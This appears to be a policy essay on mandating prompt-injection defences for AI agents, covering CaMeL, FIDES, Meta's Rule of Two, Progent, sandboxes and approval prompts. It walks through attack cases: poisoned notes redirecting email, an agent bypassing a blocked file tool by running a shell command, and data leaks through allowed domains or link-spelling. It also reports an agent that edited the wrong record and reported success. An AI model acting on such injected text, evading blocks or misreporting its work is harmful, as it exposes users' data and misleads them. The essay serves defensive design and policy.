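The US government spends roughly $100 billion a year on information technology. The research firm Gartner put worldwide spending at more than $5 trillion in 2025, so the federal share is about 2%. Some suppliers depend on agencies for much of their income, but most large software companies could survive without the government's business, as commercial software makers could when the Pentagon required Ada.

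A small customer can still change a product for everyone if one version is cheaper to maintain than two. Suppose a company makes $3 million a year in profit from federal agencies, and a protection they require costs $1 million a year. Maintaining a separate government edition would cost another $500,000 a year. If putting the protection in every copy would reduce profit from other customers by less than $500,000 a year, the company should do that. Otherwise it should sell two editions, or stop selling to agencies if the protection and the separate edition would together cost more than $3 million a year.

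Unique passwords pass this test easily because hardly any customer wants a shared one. Restrictions on agents might fail it, because many businesses want an agent that can act on a supplier's invoice or a customer's refund request. A separate government edition could also be cheap to make, because the developer might only need to change some permissions in the harness. A purchasing rule would therefore probably lead developers to sell a restricted agent to agencies and a more permissive one to everyone else.

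That would still be useful, because agencies would be safer and several years of ordinary government use would provide better evidence of feasibility than a research prototype can. But it would leave most users unprotected, and the government would need to keep its requirements steady long enough to make suppliers' investment worthwhile. The last common requirement disappeared less than two years after CISA released the form. Each agency can now ask suppliers for something different, which weakens the influence of a buyer that was already small.

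Britain is also a minor market for most makers of smart devices. Its password ban has more force because it covers every unit sold there, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by giving up government contracts. A manufacturer could still keep shared passwords on devices sold elsewhere, but that would save it almost nothing.

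## Separating the part that plans from the part that reads

The strongest candidate for an agent architecture that governments could require, by contract or by law, divides the agent between two AI models. One model plans the work without seeing any text from untrusted sources, while the other reads that text but has no tools. Versions of this design now stop nearly every attack in the standard tests, but they also prevent agents from finishing some legitimate work.

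### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else that a stranger might have written. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and keeps the quarantined model's output away from the privileged model.

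Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1. It then requests a summary of $VAR1, which the controller gets from the quarantined model and stores as $VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to display $VAR2. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it.

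Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

He also called his solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build and unpleasant to use, and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. He missed another weakness at the time. An attacker who cannot choose the agent's actions may still be able to change their details, such as the address an email goes to.

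### One request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to close this gap and described it in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison goes through their main example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

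The privileged model sees only this request. Before anything opens the notes, it writes a complete program in a restricted form of the language Python. A simplified version might look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
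send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An ordinary program called the interpreter runs these lines in order. The second and third lines call the quarantined model, which reads the notes and returns an address and a file name. The interpreter stores both as variables, and the privileged model never receives them.

The interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The tags carry over to anything derived from that value. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as no more trustworthy than the notes.

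Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the security policy for sending email, a short piece of code written in advance. Suppose the policy requires that the recipient be someone the user already trusts and have permission to read the attachment. If Bob meets both conditions, the interpreter sends the email. If the address is unfamiliar, it pauses and asks the user.

CaMeL fixes the commands first and lets untrusted text supply only the values. This works much like a parameterised query, except that the separation happens outside the language model.

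### The same request with poisoned notes

Now suppose an attacker has managed to add a line to the meeting notes. What happens next depends on what the line asks for.

If the text contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger, the agent won't carry it out, because the program has no step that opens the inbox and the only model that reads the instruction cannot call tools. At worst, the quarantined model returns nonsense instead of an address and the task fails.

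If the line gives a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may well return it. In Willison's original design, the controller would then send the document to the attacker. In CaMeL, the policy check finds that the user has never approved this address, and the interpreter asks the user before sending. The document is safe as long as the user checks the request carefully.

The line might instead name the wrong document. The policy would stop the email if Bob wasn't allowed to read that document. If he was allowed, he would receive the wrong document, because every step would satisfy the policy.

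Finally, the attacker might add a false statement to the notes, such as a new deadline. CaMeL does not protect against this, so if the user asks for a summary of the notes, the summary may contain the false deadline.

### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's guarantee concerns the sequence of actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls it control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, such as whether it sends a reminder or does nothing, but it cannot add a branch.

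Protection for the values inside those actions comes from the policies, which somebody has to write. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that carry information from one request to the next, notes that such guarantees depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete. Debenedetti and colleagues list the work of writing and maintaining policies among CaMeL's main limitations.

The guarantee also depends on some parts of the system being trustworthy. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), designs of this kind treat the user, the planning model and the tools' own code as trusted. A user who pastes a stranger's text into the request defeats the separation, and a serious mistake by the planning model will end up in the program.

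Information can also leak indirectly. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss two such flaws that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical analysis of these designs, identified in CaMeL. The first is in how CaMeL tags data. A program might set "urgent" to false, then change it to true if the notes mention a deadline. If they don't, no line touches the variable again, so the interpreter may still tag it as trusted even though the notes determined its value. The second flaw arises when a policy blocks a program and CaMeL tries again, because the pattern of failures can reveal something about the hidden data. These leaks are much narrower than a hijacked inbox, but a law that promised complete separation would promise too much.

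The difference between choosing an action and supplying its values matters more for the rule that untrusted text must not trigger a payment. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the user has triggered the payment, but the account number comes from the invoice. A drafter would need to state whether untrusted text may fill in the recipient or the amount, and CaMeL can enforce either choice.

Software can also check a written plan before the agent acts on it. Nikolaou and colleagues convert CaMeL's programs into input for a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path through a system. One of their rules lets an agent disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident team approves. If any path lacks the approval step, the checker rejects the plan and gives the planning model an example of the problem to fix. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe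 plans.

### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo*, a simulated office with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks cover email, calendars, Slack, banking and travel. In a security test, the agent works on an ordinary task while some of the data it reads contains an instruction from an attacker. The benchmark records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it followed the attacker's instruction.

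*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing design, reports a rerun of CaMeL in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded. But with no attack present, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. A competitor's rerun may not show CaMeL at its best. CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing that output, so the results depend heavily on how well the tools are documented.

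CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that, for the median task, it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. That increase would be easier to justify for protecting a bank transfer than for sorting newsletters.

Peters-Gill and colleagues provide the best recent comparison with undefended agents. They rebuilt AgentDojo so that an orchestrator agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

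| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks in the middle column succeeded at the boundary between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The instruction did not change the programs that the database agent and the orchestrator ran. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the agent that handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also sent the email.

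Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' remedy, gives agents separate channels for sending each other instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks tool output from the instruction channel. The failure it addresses matters to regulators because certifying each agent separately would not establish that a group of them is safe.

On a second benchmark, which covers industrial maintenance, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models tested, the drop was 13.4 points. With Multi-CaMeL, the drop for those two models was less than one point larger. Better planners evidently lose less performance when they have to plan without seeing the data.

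However, better models also resist more of the benchmark's attacks without the architecture. GPT-5.5 did a good deal less useful work with the architecture, though none of the attacks had succeeded without it. The case for the architecture therefore depends on attackers who adapt, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker did. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the absence of successful attacks on GPT-5.5 doesn't show it is immune, since a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model it tested.

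### Labels without a complete plan

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the labels but doesn't require the planning model to write the whole program first. The model chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and looks at the result before choosing the next (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

Each piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from both kinds of data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and anything derived from two sources can be read only by people on both lists.

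Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't allowed to see them. The permitted readers of Priya's email are Alex and Priya, and those of Marco's are Alex and Marco. Only Alex is on both lists, so the agent cannot send Marco a reply based on both emails unless Alex approves it.

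If the planning model reads an untrusted email, everything it does next becomes untrusted too, and the policies may block most of its tools. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, much as Willison proposed. The planning model can query a quarantined model about a hidden value and limit the answer to a fixed format.

Suppose the user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any of the last three emails contains a meeting request. The agent can't decide in advance whether to create one, because that depends on what is in the emails. In FIDES, the quarantined model can answer yes or no, and the planning model may read that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A malicious email could still cause the agent to create a bogus event, but a yes or no can't carry a different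 instruction to the planning model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding data alone did not stop every attack.

When nobody was attacking, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of its work across the four groups of tasks. Adding labels and policies to it, without the hidden variables, cut this to 42%. FIDES completed 50%, 34 points less than the ordinary agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies doubled to 16 points. These models are old, and a current one would probably do better.

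FIDES blocks direct flows of information but allows some indirect ones. If an agent writes to a landlord only when the user's bank balance is low, the landlord learns something about the balance just by receiving an email. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent has read something private. They also don't address leaks through timing. *The LLMbda Calculus* argues, however, that an attacker can leak information quite efficiently through an agent's choice of actions.

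### Six patterns for narrower agents

A company that builds one kind of agent may not need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

1. Action selector. The model matches the user's request to one of a few fixed actions, and never sees the results.
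2. Plan then execute. The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data.
3. Map-reduce. A separate model without tools examines each document and returns something very limited, such as whether the file is an invoice. Software or another model then combines the answers.
4. Dual model. This is Willison's design.
5. Code then execute. The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL.
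6. Context minimisation. The system deletes the user's wording once it has served its purpose, so that a trick in the request cannot influence the reply.

The patterns differ greatly in how much freedom they leave the agent. A shop's chatbot that only selects actions is immune to instructions in outside data because it doesn't read any. But it can do little more than match a customer's request, made in ordinary language, to an action on a fixed list.

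For an assistant that handles email and calendars, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the second, fourth and fifth patterns. They expect little loss of usefulness, because what strangers write should rarely determine which actions such an assistant takes. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email John. A malicious calendar entry cannot change the recipient, since the user named him, but it can change the text of the email.

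Replies to strangers are riskier. If the user asks the assistant to answer an attacker's email, a hidden instruction might cause the quarantined model to encode private information in the reply using invisible characters. Checking the address wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker is the legitimate recipient. A rule about who may read the information could, if the information were labeled accurately.

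Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers at Google and IBM, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose designs for agents that do less. A regulator could deem each of these designs to satisfy its rules for certain uses, but it would have to decide which uses are narrow enough.

### Screens, code and long tasks

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents seem poorly suited to planning in advance, because each click depends on what has just appeared. The planning model therefore writes a program with branches for what might be on the screen, such as a login page or a cookie banner. A quarantined model then reads the screen and returns which condition holds. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches,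 compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

The split worked better than one might expect, but the system completed fewer tasks and used more tokens. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the split, the divided system completed 31 on its first attempt and 62, or 57%, with five attempts, though a user would need some way of telling which attempt had worked. The quality of the planning model mattered far more than that of the model looking at the screen, so newer models should narrow the gap. The divided system processed 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planning model the full history at every step.

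The divided system also had a serious weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Almost every plan for using the web includes a step for dismissing cookie banners. The researchers placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website without leaving its approved plan. Policies help little here because a click on the screen could do anything, whereas a "send email" tool always sends email. Two further defences, which compared the screen with the page's code or asked a second model, both failed against some attacks.

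*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that coding agents may legitimately need to follow outside documentation, which a strict separation treats as untrusted text. It suggests relaxing the restrictions for material whose origin the agent can verify, such as cryptographically signed documentation. In other work on coding tools, *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to the command shell through which agents run programs.

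Labels also tend to get stricter during a task. In *APPA* (2026), a design for agents that use many tools, each new piece of data can narrow what the agent may do but never widen it. After a few hundred steps, a strict system may have marked everything untrusted and readable by nobody else. Security researchers call this label explosion, and it defeats the purpose of labels. Hiding data in variables delays the problem. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that this method adds substantial running time, and calls for principled rules on when a system may safely relax a label.

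### Early use in products

In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In the company's example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can submit. One report contains a hidden instruction to open a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment. The agent may open the file, but its contents carry the label "private". The comment tool accepts only public information, so the framework blocks the post or asks a person to approve it.

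Microsoft has also worked with GitHub, which it owns, to add labels to GitHub's connector for agents and to its command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI. Developers have to switch on the feature in both products, as they do in Agent Framework. The Agent Framework and Copilot CLI versions are experimental, and the Copilot CLI version does not yet cover every tool.

This is better evidence of feasibility than a benchmark, but much weaker than Android's years of experience with Rust. It does not show how many developers have turned the feature on, or whether their users tolerate the interruptions.

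Default settings would matter a great deal to a regulator. If a developer forgets to label a tool in Agent Framework, the system treats the tool's output as trusted and public. Microsoft acknowledges that it could do the opposite and has asked developers for their views. Under the current default, a company could truthfully report that it uses information-flow control even while an unlabelled email tool passes strangers' text to the planning model as trusted data. *APPA* shows that a system can accept unlabelled tools and still treat them cautiously.

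### Tasks that cannot be planned first

A plan written in advance works only if the right actions do not depend on what the agent will read. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by this criterion, and their percentages imply that 20 of the 97 tasks, about a fifth, require the planning model to see some data before it can choose what to do. Only 2 of the 40 email and calendar tasks are of this kind, which supports Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' view of such assistants. The share is higher for banking tasks (7 of 16) and Slack tasks (9 of 21).

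Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these by design, because it cannot distinguish a bill that asks for payment from an attack that does the same. An agent also cannot plan how to "complete the tasks due today" before it has read the to-do list. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures happened this way, when the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result.

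Designers can recover some of these tasks by listing the agent's options in advance. The agent handling travel refunds could have three: pay, refuse or pass the request to a person. The quarantined model would read the email and pick one. But a forged approval could make it pick "pay", so the payment would still need a separate check, such as looking for the department head's approval in the company's own system. This approach also fails when nobody can list the options beforehand, as when an agent investigates why a program crashes.

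These tasks limit what regulators could mandate, because a rule that every agent must finish planning before it reads would prohibit much of what people want agents to do. Even email assistants would complete fewer tasks. FIDES with GPT-4o completed 59% of AgentDojo's email and calendar tasks, compared with 75% for the ordinary agent.

A rule that applied only to particular actions would restrict the agent less. The agent could read freely and change its plans until it tried to make a payment. The system would then check whether untrusted text had influenced the decision to pay or the choice of recipient. If it had, a person would have to approve the payment. The refund agent would remain usable if approval requests were rare. Willison expects people who see too many of them to click "OK" as fast as they can.

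## Limiting an agent's tools and permissions

Simpler designs let one model both read strangers' text and choose the actions, but restrict what those actions can do. They apply least privilege without dividing the agent in two, so developers can add the restrictions to existing agents. Some of these limits already exist in personal agents sold to the public, which are a better test of feasibility than a research prototype.

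### Where each limit sits

Suppose a user asks an assistant to answer a colleague's email. Developers can limit the assistant at six points:

1. Tool list. Before the model runs, the harness decides which tools to offer it. This task needs no payment tool, so the harness leaves that out.
2. Input check. When the model requests an email, the harness compares the recipient with a policy, which might allow only the colleague.
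3. Temporary permission. The harness gives the agent access to the mailbox for this task only, so a later attack cannot use it.
4. Human approval. The harness can hold the email until the user accepts it.
5. Sandbox. If a tool call starts a program, the operating system keeps that program within a set area.
6. Network limit. Software at the edge of the sandbox refuses connections to addresses that are not on a list.

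Temporary permissions matter because a login usually gives an agent more access than a single task requires. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

Limiting one tool may leave an agent with another way to do the same thing. Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its file-reading tools from opening certain private files, including one that held the keys to a cloud account. In a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, a malicious web page contained instructions for the agent to collect those keys. The model tried the file-reading tools, which were blocked, and then ran a command that printed the file. A sandbox that blocked access to the file itself would have stopped both attempts.

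Human checks also differ in how much they depend on the model. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a fixed step, from an escalation, which happens when the agent judges that it needs help. Only the checkpoint offers much protection against prompt injection, because an attacker who controls the model can stop it from asking for help. Safin and Balta add that approval does not make an action reversible. Having the agent prepare a draft that a person can correct and submit is often safer.

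### Why an instruction is not enough

A developer could instead tell the model to ask before doing anything dangerous. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, gave that instruction to Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and a DeepSeek model, and had each judge 150 proposed actions five times. Together they allowed 78% of the openly dangerous ones. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, because an unattended agent might confirm its own request, so this figure overstates the danger when a person is watching. The models also gave the same answer all five times in only 49 to 71% of cases, depending on the model, whereas a fixed rule in ordinary code gives the same answer to the same request every time.

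Filters and special training have also done badly against persistent attackers. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes how researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers kept revising their attacks, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

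### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three properties that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send information out.

GitHub's connector for agents once let an agent read bug reports that anyone could file, open private code, and publish proposed changes. An attacker could therefore file a bug report with hidden instructions that would lead the agent to publish the private code.

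The dangerous combination can also arise when a user connects several suppliers' tools, each of which looks harmless alone. A regulator that certified every tool separately would miss it.

Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three properties, and that outbound communication is generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It does not stop malicious text from reaching the model or distorting its answer. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at higher risk and made ChatGPT somewhat less functional.

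Limits on where an agent can send data are easy to get slightly wrong. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects several cases. In one, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own. PromptArmor showed that malicious instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

In another case, Claude's chat assistant could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the assistant to spell out its user's name by following them. The assistant did so, and Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. In both cases the software enforced its rule as written, but the rule had a gap.

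### Meta's Rule of Two as a test

The trifecta covers stolen data but not a fraudulent payment or a deleted file. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property to include any change the agent can make. It applies to a session, meaning a stretch of work that begins with a fresh prompt. An inspector could write it as a score, with one point for each property that is present:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
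- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate externally.

If A + B + C is 2 or less, the agent may run unattended. If the total is 3, the agent needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". An inspector could work out most of the score from the agent's tools and data connections, without running test attacks.

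Meta applies the rule to three imaginary agents:

| Agent | Properties kept | Property restricted | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | C | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources |
| Web researcher | A and C | B | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins and little private information |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A | A filter admits only material by approved authors, and people review what it wrongly blocks |

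The web researcher is the easiest to check, since an inspector can see whether the browser is signed in to anything. The user's request might still contain private details, so Meta would limit them and warn the user.

The travel assistant can still make bookings, so on a strict count it scores 3 and complies only because a person confirms each booking. The coding agent's filter depends on correctly identifying who wrote each piece of text. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into an internal document, the filter may treat any attacker's text in it as the employee's.

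An agent's score can also change during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with web access and no private data, then permanently loses outside communication before it opens internal systems. The agent could still use what it had read online, but it could not send the private data out, even if that material contained malicious instructions.

### Harm with only two properties

Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can cause harm even without access to private data. Meta's original diagram labelled that combination "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule's private-data category also covers every sensitive system, so an agent without that access could change only things that do not matter to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

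That reply defends the rule but makes it harder to apply, because someone has to decide which systems matter. The rule also mainly protects the user. A malicious page could make the web researcher submit false forms or spam other people without affecting anything that belongs to its user. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address spam, but a public regulator would probably want to count harm to strangers too.

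An agent with private data and the power to act can be dangerous even without an attacker. The internal coding agent might misunderstand an engineer and delete a working database. The Rule of Two would still let it run unattended, but Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it.

### People who approve everything

Both the rule and most commercial agents fall back on human approval. Meta cautions that users may confirm a warning without thinking, and an Anthropic study that Willison reports suggests this is common. The researchers replaced one ordinary permission request in Claude Code sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. Claude Code's "auto mode", which decides whether to block a command instead of asking the user, would have stopped 89% of the dangerous commands.

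Paid testers may take less care than people protecting their own files, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its feature works. But the gap is very large. A law that treated a click as sufficient supervision would have allowed the weaker check in this study and might have excluded the stronger one. The phrase "another reliable means of validation" avoids that mistake by working as an equivalence clause, provided somebody can judge what is reliable.

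That judgement would be difficult even here. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could recognise an attack in which the instructions for testing software include a normal-looking step that downloads a malicious package.

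To keep approval requests rare, a system must be able to settle most requests by fixed rules and show people only those that would give the agent new powers.

### Permissions that shrink during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so a language model proposes a new policy that also allows reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack.

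A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, compares the two policies. The new policy allows more actions, so it takes effect only after approval. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This change allows fewer actions, so the system applies it automatically.

One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The policy has no rule for sending email, so the harness blocks the call. Even if the instruction also misleads the model that writes policies, adding permission to send email would expand the policy and therefore need approval.

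On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful on both, which would mean that Progent reduces usefulness much less than CaMeL does. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

Those results depend on who approves expansions of the agent's permissions. Developers can set Progent to refuse every expansion, ask a person or accept everything, and accepting everything would remove much of the protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only tool calls, so an attack could still corrupt the text of an answer. It adds that hand-written policies are prone to mistakes.

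### How much the sandbox contributes

Jing's main experiment tested a different arrangement, in which no single component both proposes and carries out an action. A planner proposes the action, a gate outside the model allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, an executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. Jing tested eight versions of the system, from direct execution to the full design, on a benchmark of 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks.

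The main result concerns 117 commands that disguise a forbidden action. A command might refer to a protected folder by an abbreviated name, or delete a file with Python code instead of the usual command.

| Version | Disguised commands allowed, out of 117 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of each command | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full design without the sandbox | 36 | 30.8% |
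| Full design with the operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The simple gate stopped the most attacks, but it had to recognise each way an attack was disguised. The sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36 because the operating system works with the actual file, whatever name or program a command uses to reach it. A rule that required a policy gate but no sandbox would have let almost a third of these attacks through.

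At first, an attacker could get a harmless script approved and then change it before it ran. When Jing made the executor check that the file still matched the approved one, the system blocked 28 of 31 attacks on the approval process, up from 19.

The full system also refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). The gate had accepted all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it allowed changes in fewer folders. A developer could probably fix some of these failures by allowing the same folders in both.

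The evidence has important limits. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. On the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 commands that properly tested it took effect, which is almost the same rate, but they were not the commands the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file on another drive, where the sandbox blocked writing but not deletion. Jing worked alone and used only one Windows computer. Each test began with a proposed action, so the results show how well the controls stop a harmful command, not how often a real agent would produce one.

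### Limits that help with ordinary mistakes

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, studied errors more than attacks. They connected GPT-4o-mini to client management software and gave it 25 tasks, once with their controls on and once with most of them off. The controls hid actions the user wasn't permitted to take, checked inputs and held sensitive work for approval. If a request could refer to several clients, the software prompted the user to choose one.

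With the controls, the agent completed 23 tasks and made no harmful changes. Without them, it completed 17 and changed the wrong client's records twice. In one test, a user asked it to update John's phone number when there were three clients called John. The agent picked the wrong one and reported success. Ordinary permission checks could not catch this, because the user was entitled to edit all three records.

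The restricted agent finished more work partly because the controls returned useful error messages, such as a list of missing fields, while the unrestricted version often received only a general failure notice. A developer could improve the messages without restricting the agent, so the experiment does not show that limits themselves make agents more productive.

The controls added about 1.5 seconds to each routine action, and a person had to step in on 8 of the 25 tasks, which is a lot of supervision for an agent meant to save time. Sohail and Haider tested their own product, ran each task only once per version and used an old model.

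### What personal agents already do

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots, its always-on personal agents, to subscribers paying $20 a month. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says a Dot might notice an increase in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or find that a television has dropped in price and start a refund request once the user approves.

Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager. Purchases in the US go through ChatGPT's Wallet feature, where the user approves them. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. Unless OpenAI restricts who can email them, strangers will be able to send text directly to the agents.

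A Dot that reads the web, uses private accounts and makes purchases scores 3 on Meta's test, so it would need supervision. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four settings for connected apps, depending on the account and the app:

1. Always ask, even before reading.
2. Read freely, but ask before making changes.
3. Approve low-risk actions automatically.
4. Allow all supported actions without further approval.

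OpenAI lists sending email, deleting files and making purchases among the actions that may need extra review. It offers the fourth setting only for some individual apps or accounts, and warns that the setting carries higher risk. It also withholds the "Always allow" button for actions that need extra safety review. A product on general sale already has these limits, so a regulator could reasonably treat requiring approval for purchases as feasible.

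A strict Rule of Two would go much further. It would rule out the fourth setting for an agent that reads strangers' text and holds private data, unless some other reliable check replaced the user. The third setting would also be a problem, because the rule makes no exception for small changes. An action can be riskier than it looks. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval until researchers showed that opening such an email could leak links to the user's private files through images in the message.

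Even reading a web page can break the rule. A Dot that has seen the user's internet bill and then opens an unfamiliar website could put private details in the web address it requests. A compliant version could use two sessions. The first would read the bill with no outside access and record only the price and speed. The second would use those two figures to search for a better deal, with no access to the user's accounts. Splitting the task this way would work for the internet bill, but it would be awkward for an assistant meant to notice connections across someone's whole life.

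Meta has the same problem with its own agent, Muse, which also connects to users' accounts. When Meta published the Rule of Two, it conceded that some popular uses would be hard to fit into it, such as background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. An always-on assistant is one such process.

A ban on unattended agents that score 3 would therefore remove much of what these companies sell. Requiring approval before an agent pays anyone new would disrupt their business far less, since OpenAI already asks users to approve Wallet purchases.

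## What governments already ask of agents

Security agencies in several countries already recommend particular architectures for AI agents, but these recommendations are not binding. The laws that bind developers mostly require them to manage risks, publish plans or reach a broadly stated level of security, and leave the design to them. European law has the most direct way to make such requirements more specific about design, because it lets technical standards fill in the detail.

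### Advice from six security agencies

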